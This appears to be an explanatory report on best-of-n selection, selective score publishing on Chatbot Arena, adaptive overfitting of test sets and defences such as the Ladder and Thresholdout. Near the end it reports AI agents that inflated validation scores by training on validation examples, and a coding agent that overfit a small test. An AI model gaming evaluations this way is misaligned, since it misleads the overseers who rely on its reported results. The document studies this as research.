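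In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) bound how far the chosen answer falls short of a good one. One term of the bound shrinks roughly as 1/n, because a larger sample is more likely to include a good answer. The other grows as ε√n, where ε is the scorer's typical error on ordinary answers, because a larger sample also includes rarer answers on which the scorer may be badly wrong. They also construct cases in which the shortfall actually grows with √n.

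In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove under fairly general conditions that true quality has at most one turning point as n grows. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. In one of their experiments, the scorer scored 95% of answers correctly but ranked the top-scoring 5% in reverse. From about n = 50, choosing at random with a tuned preference for high-scoring answers gave about 10% more true quality than always choosing the top-scoring one.

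The fall can be steep. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small language model answer questions with known answers, so they could check each choice exactly.

| Test | Best accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

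Subtracting a penalty for answers unlike the model's usual ones prevented most of the fall in accuracy on GSM8K, where the model scored 81.1% at n = 512 with the penalty. The penalty helped less on BigBench-Hard, which differed more from the data used to set the penalty up.

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, compared an accurate checker with flawed ones for choosing a simulated robot's actions. The checker predicted the results of up to 75 candidate actions at a time and picked one. The researchers ran 60 tasks, deliberately distorting the checker's predictions in some. Going from one candidate to 75 cut the share of runs that broke a safety rule from 10.3% to 4.5% with an accurate checker, but only to 9.1% with distorted ones. With distorted checkers, more candidates still helped on average but increased violations on some tasks.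 In one task that involved placing a banana, violations rose from 40% to 80% between 5 and 50 candidates, though each setting had only ten runs.

They also tried discarding every action that the checker predicted to be unsafe. With errors in the predicted positions of objects, the number of times an unsafe action was still chosen rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. The filter couldn't remove these actions because the checker had predicted they were safe.

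In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied models that rewrite a program until it first passes a set of tests, instead of picking the best of many variants. More attempts can't lower the chance that a passing program is wrong. When wrong programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

The best number of candidates to compare also depends on how much data the scorer was trained on. Aouad and colleagues trained scorers on 600 to 300,000 comparisons of answers and, for each scorer, found the number of candidates, up to 8,192, that gave the highest true quality. That peak rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. More training data therefore justifies comparing more candidates, but the returns diminish quickly.

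### Is finding the best variant the point?

A developer accused of shopping for a good score can reasonably reply that benchmarks exist to help people find the best variant. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) criticise private testing on Chatbot Arena, but they note that developers commonly finish with several candidates, each better at different tasks, and have to choose one. In the 27-variant example, picking the top scorer gains 4 points of general quality over picking at random. Even if the scores were pure luck, the winner would be no worse on average than any other variant.

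The defence justifies choosing the top-scoring variant as long as higher scores go with higher quality all the way up to the winner's score. It doesn't justify publishing that score as an estimate of the winner's quality. The same 27 tests that improved the choice by 4 points made the score about 10 points too high, so publishing it could mislead customers even if the developer chose well. Retesting the winner on fresh data would correct the score without changing the choice.

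The defence can fail even for the choice itself if there is a blind spot, meaning a flaw that the gate does not measure and that more data of the same kind would not reveal. Suppose 1% of variants have learned a trick that always puts them at the top of the ranking but makes them 20 points worse in real use. The other variants are as in the example, with the original amount of data.

| Variants tested | Chance the winner uses the trick | Average real gain over an ordinary variant |
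|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | +1.2 |
| 10 | 10% | +0.9 |
| 27 | 24% | −1.7 |
| 100 | 63% | −10.9 |

Testing five variants and picking the best helps, but with 27 the developer would do better to pick one at random. Even unlimited data per variant would not change the chance of picking one that uses the trick, because the trick scores well on the test every time.

The winning score keeps rising both before and after this turning point, so the developer can't detect it from the scores. Khalaf and colleagues' method for finding the best n requires a sample of candidates that a more reliable judge has also scored. For a release gate, that would mean also measuring some variants with a test that can catch what the gate misses.

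## Private testing of variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of best-of-n selection among whole models comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares AI models. Academic researchers launched it in 2023. It was later renamed LMArena, and the company that runs it is now called Arena. Some developers privately tested many variants there and published only one variant's score. In 2025, researchers accused Arena of letting this practice distort its rankings. Arena denied it, partly because the two sides were measuring different things.

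### How votes become a rank

A visitor to the site types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking.

A simple average of wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives each competitor a strength β and assumes that

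P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(β_j − β_i)).

Arena finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts each strength β to a score of 1000 + (400/ln 10)·β. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their battles, and one with a 17-point lead about 52%.

Singh and colleagues calculate the uncertainty of such a score. If a model faces equally strong opponents, n votes give its score a standard error of about 347/√n points, which is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. The published rank allows for this, as it is one plus the number of models that are ahead by more than the uncertainty.

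Arena has no fixed pass mark, but a developer that wants to announce a new model as the best on the board has to beat the current leader, so the leader's score serves as one. If a private variant falls short, the public doesn't see its score, because Arena publishes scores only for models that people can use. LMArena defends this rule by saying that it lets the community check the results.

Singh and colleagues suspect that some developers had long used the board this way. An experimental version of Google's Gemini took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model displaced it on 20 November, and another Gemini regained the lead a day later. They think it unlikely that a developer could top the board twice in a week without testing several variants in parallel. Timing alone is weak evidence, because a large company may finish two models in the same month. They therefore looked for the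 variants directly.

### The search for private variants

Eight of the thirteen researchers worked at Cohere, a developer with its own models on the leaderboard. They had noticed that one of these models appeared in fewer battles than rival companies' models. When they asked Arena about it in November 2024, they learned that some developers were privately testing several variants.

The audit combined records of about 2 million battles and covered 243 public models from 42 developers. Arena removes private models from the data it releases, so Singh and colleagues also collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025. In each battle, they asked the anonymous models for their names and developers. They attributed 64 private models to ten organisations and could not identify another 14.

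Meta had 27 private variants on the main board in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Google had 10 and Amazon had 7. Another 16 Meta variants appeared in about 500 further battles on Arena's separate board for models that interpret images, for a total of 43.

This method can misattribute a model. Some of Arena's own experimental systems introduced themselves as ChatGPT. Four of the 27 variants were attributed to Meta from only one or two replies, though just over half were attributed from more than twenty. In a published reply to the audit, Arena disputed several of its figures but not the count of 27, and said that larger labs submit more models because they develop more. Nobody outside Meta knows how much the 27 variants differed from one another. Some could have been the same model under two names, as happened in one of Cohere's own tests.

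The two sides also disagree about who could test privately. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs and call the practice an undisclosed policy that favoured a few companies. Arena answers that it published its rules on 1 March 2024, that any developer may submit as many variants as Arena's system can handle, and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in the first months of 2025. Both accounts could be accurate, because a rule open to everyone still mostly helps the developers who know about it and have many variants to test.

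### Two experiments on the live board

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, under two names without telling Arena that the two were identical. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them.

Arena objected that the write-up left out the confidence intervals. Arena gives the scores as 1069, plus or minus 27, and 1054, plus or minus about 20, and says that overlapping intervals provide no evidence of a difference in rank. If these are 95% intervals, the gap between the two scores has a standard error of about 17 points, and two identical models would finish about 14 points apart on average. The observed 15-point gap is therefore due to chance, as both sides accept. Singh and colleagues argue that a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from that chance variation.

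The second experiment used two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better on some internal benchmarks. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. If these scores were as uncertain as those of the first pair, luck alone would produce a gap of 38 points or more only about 3% of the time. However, Singh and colleagues describe these as the highest and lowest scores obtained, so a typical gap may have been smaller. The experiment suggests that variants of the same model can really differ on Arena, but one pair isn't enough to tell how much they usually differ.

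### The simulated gain and Arena's reply

To estimate the benefit of testing more variants, Singh and colleagues drew the true scores of up to 50 variants from a normal distribution centred on 1200, took the highest, and averaged the result over 100 repetitions. In a second simulation, a developer whose models were weaker on average tested several in private and picked the best, and it overtook a stronger rival that submitted only one.

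The size of the gain is unclear. In the revised preprint, Singh and colleagues give it as about 100 points for ten variants in the summary of findings, but 50 points for twenty variants in an appendix. By the expected-maximum calculation in the previous section, the variants' true scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the first gain and about 27 to produce the second. Singh and colleagues give no figure in the abstract published by NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, and their conference slides keep the two-developer simulation without stating a gain in points.

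Arena's main objection, which is correct, is that the result depends entirely on a standard deviation that Singh and colleagues chose arbitrarily. The simulation draws true scores and adds no voting noise, so it doesn't measure luck.

Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, describes a different simulation, which started from real Arena data and submitted many copies of one model. The best of 50 copies, each with 3,000 votes, scored only about 11 points too high. The note also argues that the original simulation fails to separate the choice of a better variant, which a benchmark exists to help with, from luck in the votes, which fades as more votes arrive.

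The 11-point figure is easy to check. With 3,000 votes, the standard error is about 6.3 points, and the best of 50 equally good variants is expected to lead the average by 2.25 standard errors, or about 14 points. A 14-point lead corresponds to winning 52% of votes. Singh and colleagues get 17.7 points for the same case in their appendix because they use the large-n approximation √(2 ln n). The two sides' estimates of the effect of luck alone therefore differ by only about 7 points, and the direct calculation falls between them.

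Arena's choice of 3,000 votes matters. According to its published policies, a score can settle after as few as 1,000, though it typically takes more. At 1,000 votes, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants would look about 22 points better than it is.

Arena also says that selection bias quickly goes to zero because new votes keep coming in. How quickly depends on whether Arena keeps counting the old votes. If it pools them with the new ones, a winner chosen on n votes keeps n/(n + m) of its original bias after m fresh votes. A model that starts 14 points too high after 3,000 private votes would still be about 7 points too high after 3,000 fresh ones, and cutting the bias to a tenth would take 27,000. If Arena instead scored the released model on fresh votes alone, the bias would disappear immediately, but the score would be noisier at first.

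### Luck or real differences

Real variants probably differ, which changes the calculation. The table uses the variance formula from the previous section to split the lead of the best of 50 variants, each with 3,000 votes.

| Standard deviation of true Arena scores | Winner's apparent lead | Luck | Real lead on Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 5 | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| 10 | 27 | 8 | 19 |
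| 20 | 47 | 4 | 43 |

The more the variants truly differ, the larger the gain from private testing and the smaller the part of it that comes from luck. Singh and colleagues work through the last case in their appendix, get about 56 points with a rougher approximation, and call the whole amount bias. But about 43 of the 47 points would remain with fresh votes, so most of the gain isn't bias in the sense of a score that overstates how the model does on Arena.

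Arena's argument about luck is therefore strong, at least once a model has several thousand votes. But it doesn't refute Singh and colleagues' larger claim, since a developer who can choose among many variants may gain far more than 11 points, depending on the spread of the variants. If luck accounts for its expected share of the 38-point gap between the two Aya-Vision-32B versions, their true scores came from a distribution with a standard deviation of about 24 points, but an estimate from one pair is very unreliable. Meta knows the spread of its own 27 variants, and Arena presumably does too, but neither has published it.

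Whether a real gain is fair depends on how people interpret the leaderboard. Suppose one developer's variants average 20 points below a rival's, with a standard deviation of 20, and it releases the best of 27. That model will usually beat a single submission picked at random from the rival's variants. The leaderboard would then rank the two released models correctly, and someone choosing between them would lose nothing. But it would mislead anyone who took the ranking as evidence of which company generally makes better models, or who assumed that both companies had the same chance to choose among variants.

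### Models that suit Arena's voters

A variant can also have a real lead on Arena that doesn't carry over to other uses. Arena says that any substantial boost has to come from a substantial improvement in the model, but a model can get better at pleasing Arena's voters without becoming more useful elsewhere.

Private testing gives developers data as well as scores. Arena shares conversations from tests of unreleased models with their developers to help them improve the models, so developers with more variants on the site receive more data. Singh and colleagues also found that 7.3% of the prompts Cohere's models received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

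To measure how much training on Arena data helps, the researchers fine-tuned a small language model three times with the same amount of training, changing only the share of examples that came from Arena battles. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with an AI model judging the answers. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

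| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to Arena. Arena replies that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions with no human votes, so the result is not evidence about Arena scores. That seems too strong, because ArenaHard's rankings correlate closely with the live leaderboard's, and a model that does twice as well on prompts from Arena's users would probably gain some points there. Nobody has measured how many. The flat MMLU results don't show whether the gain is specific to Arena either. Training on real conversations could well make a model better at conversation in general, which a multiple-choice exam would not measure.

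### The Llama 4 Maverick affair

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and one of its models, Maverick, immediately ranked second on Chatbot Arena. The ranked version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was different from the one people could download. Skila AI, a technology site, reports that the experimental version scored 1417 and that the downloadable one later ranked 32nd.

In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customised for human preference, and that Meta's reading of the rules did not match what LMArena expected. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and promised to change its policies.

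Meta's own explanation is known mostly from second-hand reports. According to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*, a news summary, Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle attributed other people's failure to reproduce the results to differences between cloud services. Those differences could explain some uneven performance after launch, but not why Arena had a different version.

Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit", The Decoder reports. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* also quotes him as saying that the team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results, and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, lost confidence in everyone involved.

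The 27 private variants and the Maverick affair are separate problems with separate remedies, though people often cite them together. If Meta had tested only one variant, submitted that one to Arena and released another, the published score would have been just as misleading. More votes on the experimental version would have made its score more precise but would not have measured the model that people downloaded. Testing the released model exposed the difference. The affair does bear on the argument about real differences, because two versions of one model ended up about 30 places apart. This suggests that tuning for voters' preferences can matter far more than luck in the votes.

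### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. For private testing, they recommended that Arena permanently publish the score of every variant submitted to it and set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time for each developer. They also recommended that Arena retire proprietary and open models at equal rates, choose battles to reduce uncertainty in the rankings, and publish a full list of removed models. According to the audit, 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, while Arena officially listed only 47 as retired.

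In its reply, Arena promised to label retired models and to state explicitly that all developers may test several variants before release. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until that model had 2,000 fresh votes. A developer that tested exactly ten equally strong variants, with 2,000 votes each, would avoid this label even though its best score would be about 12 points too high on average.

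LMArena (2025) dropped the threshold in the policy it issued in September. It marks the score of any model first tested anonymously as preliminary until "enough fresh votes" have come in after release, but it no longer specifies how many are enough. Developers may still test several variants. LMArena gives them the results privately, and they can withdraw an unreleased model before its test is finished.

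Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a version of the policy updated on 30 April 2026, adds rules that seem designed to prevent a repeat of the Maverick case. A developer may have a model's score published before general release if it publicly commits to releasing the model within two weeks and confirms in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test it again. Nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated and apparently newer version, keeps these rules and tightens the definition of a public release.

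Arena has dealt with substitution more firmly than with selection. The current rules don't require anyone to publish how many variants a developer tested, and only the capacity of Arena's system limits that number. The preliminary label is a reasonable way to deal with lucky scores if Arena waits for plenty of fresh votes. It doesn't correct for variants that suit Arena's voters particularly well, because the fresh votes come from the same kind of voters.

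### Judging a lead without knowing the number of variants

Without that record, outsiders can't correct a published score for the number of attempts. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) instead ask how many hidden variants there would have to be before luck could plausibly explain a published lead.

The size of the correction depends on how alike the variants are, because similar models tested on a fixed set of questions share much of the chance error in their scores. In Yang and Chen's scenarios, 27 related variants need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. On Arena, the correction should probably be closer to the one for 27 independent variants, because each variant faces its own prompts and voters. Even the two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B finished 17 points apart.

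Yang and Chen applied their method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their results on fixed benchmarks. They looked at 394 cases in which one developer's model ranked just above another's. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to be convincing even if the developer had tested only one variant. The top model's lead was large enough to pass that test, and would still be convincing if its developer had tested 13 to 17 hidden variants, depending on how alike they were. Under one assumption about their similarity, that limit fell to about eight when Yang and Chen allowed for uncertainty in their own inputs.

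These numbers assume that the developer fixed its list of variants before seeing any scores from the board. Yang and Chen therefore suggest that boards ask developers for the number of candidates and a record showing that they fixed the list in advance. They add that a declared number alone would not prove this.

### Paid evaluations and faster rankings

Arena now earns money from the developers it ranks. In September 2025, it announced AI Evaluations, a commercial service for businesses, model labs and software developers who want to know how models perform with real users (LMArena, 2025). By June 2026, it was reporting $100 million in annualised revenue (Arena, 2026). There is no evidence that customers get better ranks. But Arena has a commercial reason to keep private testing attractive to large labs, and publishing every private score would make it less attractive. Arena's critics also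 had interests of their own, since most of them worked for a company that competes on the leaderboard.

In July 2026, Arena (2026) introduced AutoEval, which scores a new model before people have voted on it. Arena trained a reward model on millions of past votes to predict which of two answers people will prefer. AutoEval has the new model answer real prompts from the site, then compares its answers with existing ones, using the reward model's predictions in place of human votes. It produces a ranking in under an hour. Arena labels these scores "AutoEval" on the public board and updates them when enough human votes arrive.

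Arena tested AutoEval on models released after the end of April 2026, when the reward model's training data ended. Its rankings correlated with those from human votes at more than 0.98. In comparisons among more than 40 models, it picked the better model over 90% of the time when the true gap was more than 10 points, and every time when the gap was more than 15.

Arena suggests using AutoEval to shortlist models from a large pool before a full live test. Human votes on the shortlisted models would then be fresh data, which protects against luck in the first round. But such a fast test also makes it practical to compare far more variants. Choosing the top scorers from so many on a reward model's score risks picking variants that score well because of its mistakes, as Gao and colleagues found with individual answers. Arena's accuracy figures come from models that developers had already chosen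 to release, so they don't show how well AutoEval would rank hundreds of similar variants from one training run, or how far its score for the top one could be trusted.

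## Learning from failed attempts

Developers usually use earlier results on the same items to choose each new variant, though the calculations so far mostly assume that they don't. Tailoring a new variant to the items that earlier ones missed can produce a false pass. Researchers call this adaptive overfitting. The risk depends on how much the results reveal about the items, and counting the sequences of results that a developer might see gives an upper limit on it.

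### Counting possible histories

Suppose the gate gives one-bit feedback, "pass" or "fail", and testing stops at the first pass. The developer chooses the first variant before seeing any result. The second attempt happens only if the first fails, so the developer could choose the second variant in advance. The same is true of the third attempt, which happens only after two failures, and of every later one. K attempts therefore involve at most K variants, and the test items don't influence which variants those are. Random choices don't change this, because the developer could make them in advance too.

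The chance that at least one of these variants passes falsely is at most the sum of their separate chances. This is the union bound:

P(at least one false pass) ≤ K · a

For ten attempts with a = 6%, the bound is 60%. That is higher than the 46% for independent attempts, but it holds regardless of how the developer responds to failures or how correlated the results are.

The number of possible variants grows quickly if testing continues on the same items after a pass. The second variant can then depend on whether the first passed, and the third can depend on which of the four possible pairs of results came before it. Three attempts involve up to 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 possible variants, and K attempts involve up to 2^K − 1. The number also grows quickly if each attempt's score is returned, even if testing stops at the first pass. A failed attempt at the 200-item gate can have any score from 0 to 179,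 so there are 180^9, or about 2 × 10^20, possible sequences of scores before the tenth attempt.

*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) applies this argument in a system that tests every update to a machine-learning model. In one mode, the system retires the test items once an update passes. The developers may then use the old items for development, and the next update is tested on new ones. Work can continue after a pass, but the only possible history of results on a set still in use is a run of failures.

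### What each arrangement costs

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average can stray by luck, turns these counts into numbers of items. Suppose the pass mark is 2 points above the true rate that the gate is meant to enforce, so the margin is ε = 0.02. An unacceptable variant chosen without reference to the n items then passes with probability at most exp(−2nε²). To keep the total chance of a false pass below 5% across M possible variants, the gate needs

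n ≥ (ln M + ln 20) / (2ε²).

The last column of the table uses a tighter limit for pass/fail items, assuming a required rate of 90% and a pass mark of 92%.

| Arrangement | Possible variants, M | Items needed (Hoeffding) | Items needed (tighter limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1 | 3,700 | 1,300 |
| 1,000 one-bit attempts, stopping at the first pass | 1,000 | 12,400 | 4,200 |
| 1,000 one-bit attempts, stopping at the tenth pass | 3 × 10^23 | 71,000 | 24,000 |
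| 1,000 one-bit attempts, no stopping | 2^1000 | 870,000 | 294,000 |

The number of items needed grows with the logarithm of M, so a thousand attempts with a stop need only about three times as many items as one attempt. Renggli and colleagues estimate that two to four engineers can label 30,000 to 60,000 simple items in a day. At that rate, one engineer could label the 12,400 items in less than a day and the 870,000 in about two months with no days off. Even 870,000 is fewer than the 12.4 million items needed to draw fresh ones for each of a thousand attempts.

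The 870,000 comes from a crude count, and there are several ways to reduce it. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the widest possible spread of scores, but scores near 90% vary less than scores near 50%, which is why the last column is smaller. Limiting the number of passes helps more. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) relies on the fact that a history of mostly identical answers has a short description. If only B of m answers can be the rarer kind, there are at most about m^B possible histories instead of 2^m.

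A gate that compares a variant with the incumbent needs fewer items when the two are similar, since only items on which they differ can change the result. For 32 unrestricted attempts, a one-point margin and 99.99% reliability, Renggli and colleagues reduce the requirement from about 640,000 items to 67,000 when the two models disagree on at most 10% of them. Adding random noise to the answers can make the required number of items grow with the square root of the number of revealing answers, instead of in direct proportion.

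### An attack that works one bit at a time

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that proves someone could exploit the large number of possible histories. It works on contests like those on Kaggle, where participants see the test questions and submit lists of answers. For yes/no questions, the attacker submits many random lists, keeps those that score above 50%, and answers each question with the majority vote of the kept lists. Each kept list matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages.

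Blum and Hardt simulated a contest with 12,000 questions, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The final list of answers scored far too well on those 4,000 but did no better than random guessing on the other 8,000. By a rough calculation, 1,000 random lists would be enough to raise the public score to about 61%.

The attacker only needs to know whether each list scored above half, so unlimited pass/fail results from a gate with a 50% pass mark would be enough. If testing stopped at the first pass, the attack would end after about two submissions. A release gate is harder to attack if its items are secret, because the developer can't choose a model's answer to each one separately.

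### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt propose the Ladder as a way to keep a public leaderboard accurate under this kind of pressure. The organiser sets a step size η, such as 2 points, and handles each submission as follows:

1. Calculate its score on the hidden items.
2. If the score beats the best reported so far by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and report it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, report the old best again.

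The participant learns nothing from small differences, and a score between 0 and 100% can rise by η only about 1/η times. When the improvements came and what they were therefore fully describe a history. For 1,000 submissions and a 2-point step, the proof's upper bound is about 2^916 histories, little better than the crude count of 2^1,000. For a million submissions, the bound is about 2^1,434 instead of 2^1,000,000. The Ladder's guarantee is most useful when there are very many submissions.

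With a suitable step, the best reported score after k submissions is very likely to differ from the best true score by at most a constant times (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). If the board returns precise scores, the error can grow as √(k/n). Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error much below √(log(k)/n), even if participants choose every submission in advance.

A fixed step is hard to choose before a contest, so Blum and Hardt also give a version of the Ladder that sets the step from how much the new and old submissions differ item by item. They describe its significance test as mainly heuristic. When they replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality through this version, the rankings barely changed. The contest had little overfitting to begin with, so the replay is evidence that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest.

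The Ladder's guarantee assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant controls. This is a practical concern because a Baidu team used several accounts in an image-recognition contest. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that causes severe overfitting when the test is small. The Ladder also suits a release gate less well than a leaderboard, because it estimates the best score so far and gives no separate estimate for a variant that failed to improve on it.

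### The reusable holdout

A holdout is a set of data kept back from training and used to check the result. Dwork and colleagues designed a method, called Thresholdout, for checking many models against the same one. The developer has full access to the training data but can reach the holdout only through a program, which does the following for each model:

1. Calculate the model's scores on the training data and on the holdout.
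2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, plus some random noise, return the training score.
3. If they differ by more, return the holdout score with noise added, and subtract one from a budget B.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

If the training and holdout scores agree, the developer learns only that, and if they differ, the noise hides the influence of any single item. Dwork and colleagues prove that all the answers are very likely to be within a chosen tolerance of the truth until the budget, B, runs out. The number of holdout items needed grows with the logarithm of the number of questions and roughly with the square root of B. Only detected overfitting uses up the budget, so a developer whose models do about as well on the holdout as in training can ask a huge number of questions.

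One test of Thresholdout used 10,000 training and 10,000 holdout examples with purely random labels, so no model could truly be right more than 50% of the time. A simulated analyst kept the variables that seemed to predict the label in both sets, then combined the best 500 into a model. The model scored over 63% on the ordinary holdout. With Thresholdout, the overfitting essentially disappeared. In a second simulation, 20 variables did predict the label, and the analyst still found a good model with Thresholdout.

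The constants in the proof are so large that, for 1,000 questions, a budget of ten, a 2-point tolerance and a 5% chance of error, the published formula requires more than 400 million items. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their simulations. These settings worked, but the guarantee doesn't cover them. The method also needs training data drawn from the same population as the holdout. A gate that tests for dangerous behaviour may have no such training set, and therefore no training score to return.

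### What happened in practice

Two large studies in 2019 found that reusing test sets had inflated machine-learning results surprisingly little, even though researchers had been doing it for years with none of these protections.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, examined 120 Kaggle competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Kaggle randomly splits the test items into a public part, which gives participants a score after each submission, and a private part, which determines the final ranking. If participants had fitted their models to the public items, public scores would have risen while private scores stalled.

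In 33 of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, public and private scores stayed close together across all submissions. The exception, whose public and private split wasn't properly random, was one of five competitions with unusually large average gaps between the two scores. The other four had very small or effectively small test sets, one of them based on only seven people. The largest of the 34 competitions had 35,247 submissions and showed little sign of overfitting, even among the top 10%. In two of the other most popular competitions, the top submissions' public and private scores differed by about a point, but the public score was higher in only one of them.

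Roelofs and colleagues did find signs of a small effect from reusing test sets. Gaps too large to be explained by chance were most common among the top submissions and least common among teams' first submissions. With large test sets, however, even a tiny gap can be statistically significant. The researchers suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum and question whether limiting reuse makes machine learning more reliable.

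In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had used intensively for almost a decade. They repeated the original collection process to gather 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, then tested old and new models on these images.

| Benchmark | Fall in accuracy on new images | Gain on new images per point gained on old ones |
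|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 11 to 14 points | 1.1 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 to 15 points | 1.7 points |

The last column suggests that overfitting didn't cause the falls. Later models came after more years of tuning on the old images, so overfitting should have made their gains over earlier models smaller on the new images. The gains were larger instead, and the models' ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. When they chose ImageNet pictures that more human labellers had agreed on, average accuracy rose 2 points above its original level instead of falling by 12. They couldn't rule out overfitting that lowered every model's accuracy by about the same amount.

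If models keep the same ranking on new data, a developer can still choose the best one, but a gate compares a score with a fixed pass mark. The top ImageNet model scored 82.9% on the old images and 72.2% on the new ones, so it would have passed an 80% gate only on the old images. Reusing the old images probably didn't cause the drop, but the old score would still have misled a developer who relied on it.

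In a Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson, one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team fell from first on the public leaderboard to eighth on the final one. *MLE-bench* (2024), a benchmark that tests AI agents on old Kaggle problems, uses the private leaderboards because submissions sometimes overfit the public ones. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) found that public and private scores generally move together, though both can vary considerably.

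### Automated search

An AI agent can make many more attempts than a person, and it may exploit patterns that a person would ignore. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested whether this leads to more overfitting. They had Claude-based agents develop models on eight datasets, including image recognition and language modelling, for up to several hundred rounds. The agents saw each model's score on a hidden validation set. Validation sets measured in examples had at least 5,000 each. The agents never saw the scores on a second hidden set, and these stayed close to the validation scores throughout.

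They then replaced the scores with one bit of feedback: whether the new model beat the agent's previous best. The agents did as well or slightly better on all eight datasets. This feedback also made a guarantee possible through the same counting argument. With 5,000 validation examples and at most 50 attempts, the seventh improvement can have about 14 million possible histories, so its measured accuracy is very likely to be within 4.7 percentage points of its true accuracy.

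Bertran and colleagues think the agents avoided overfitting because good strategies are short to describe, an idea they take from *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021). To test this, they summarised each strategy in at most 32 tokens (short pieces of text) and gave the summary to a new agent with no access to the validation data. The new agent came within 5% of the original result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. A description that short can hold little information about the peculiarities of thousands of test items. But the formal guarantee is weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 examples, it allows an error of about 20 points.

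The results changed when the agents could read the validation examples and were told to maximise the validation score by any means. For some tasks, the researchers also made the validation set smaller or added errors to its labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was then more than 10% better than the result on the second hidden set, often because agents had trained on the validation examples. New agents working from short summaries couldn't reproduce these gains, so testing whether they can may be a way to detect this kind of overfitting. This check caught all 38 cases and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64.

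An agent can overfit a small test even without such instructions. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a way to estimate a model's score on 107 computer-use tasks from 32 of them. It developed its methods using results from six models. Over 34 candidate methods, the average error on those six fell from 2.43 points to 0.01, while the error on a seventh, unseen model went from 3.90 to 4.00. One unseen model is too few to measure the size of the effect, but the search did not improve the estimate for that model.

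Evidence from conventional automated tuning is mixed too. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reanalysed searches over training settings and found no such overfitting in about 60% of runs. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites an estimate for agents that reuse validation data on Kaggle problems: choosing the final submission by its test score would raise their medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points. Part of that gain would come from picking submissions that scored well on the test by luck, so the estimate overstates the harm from reuse.

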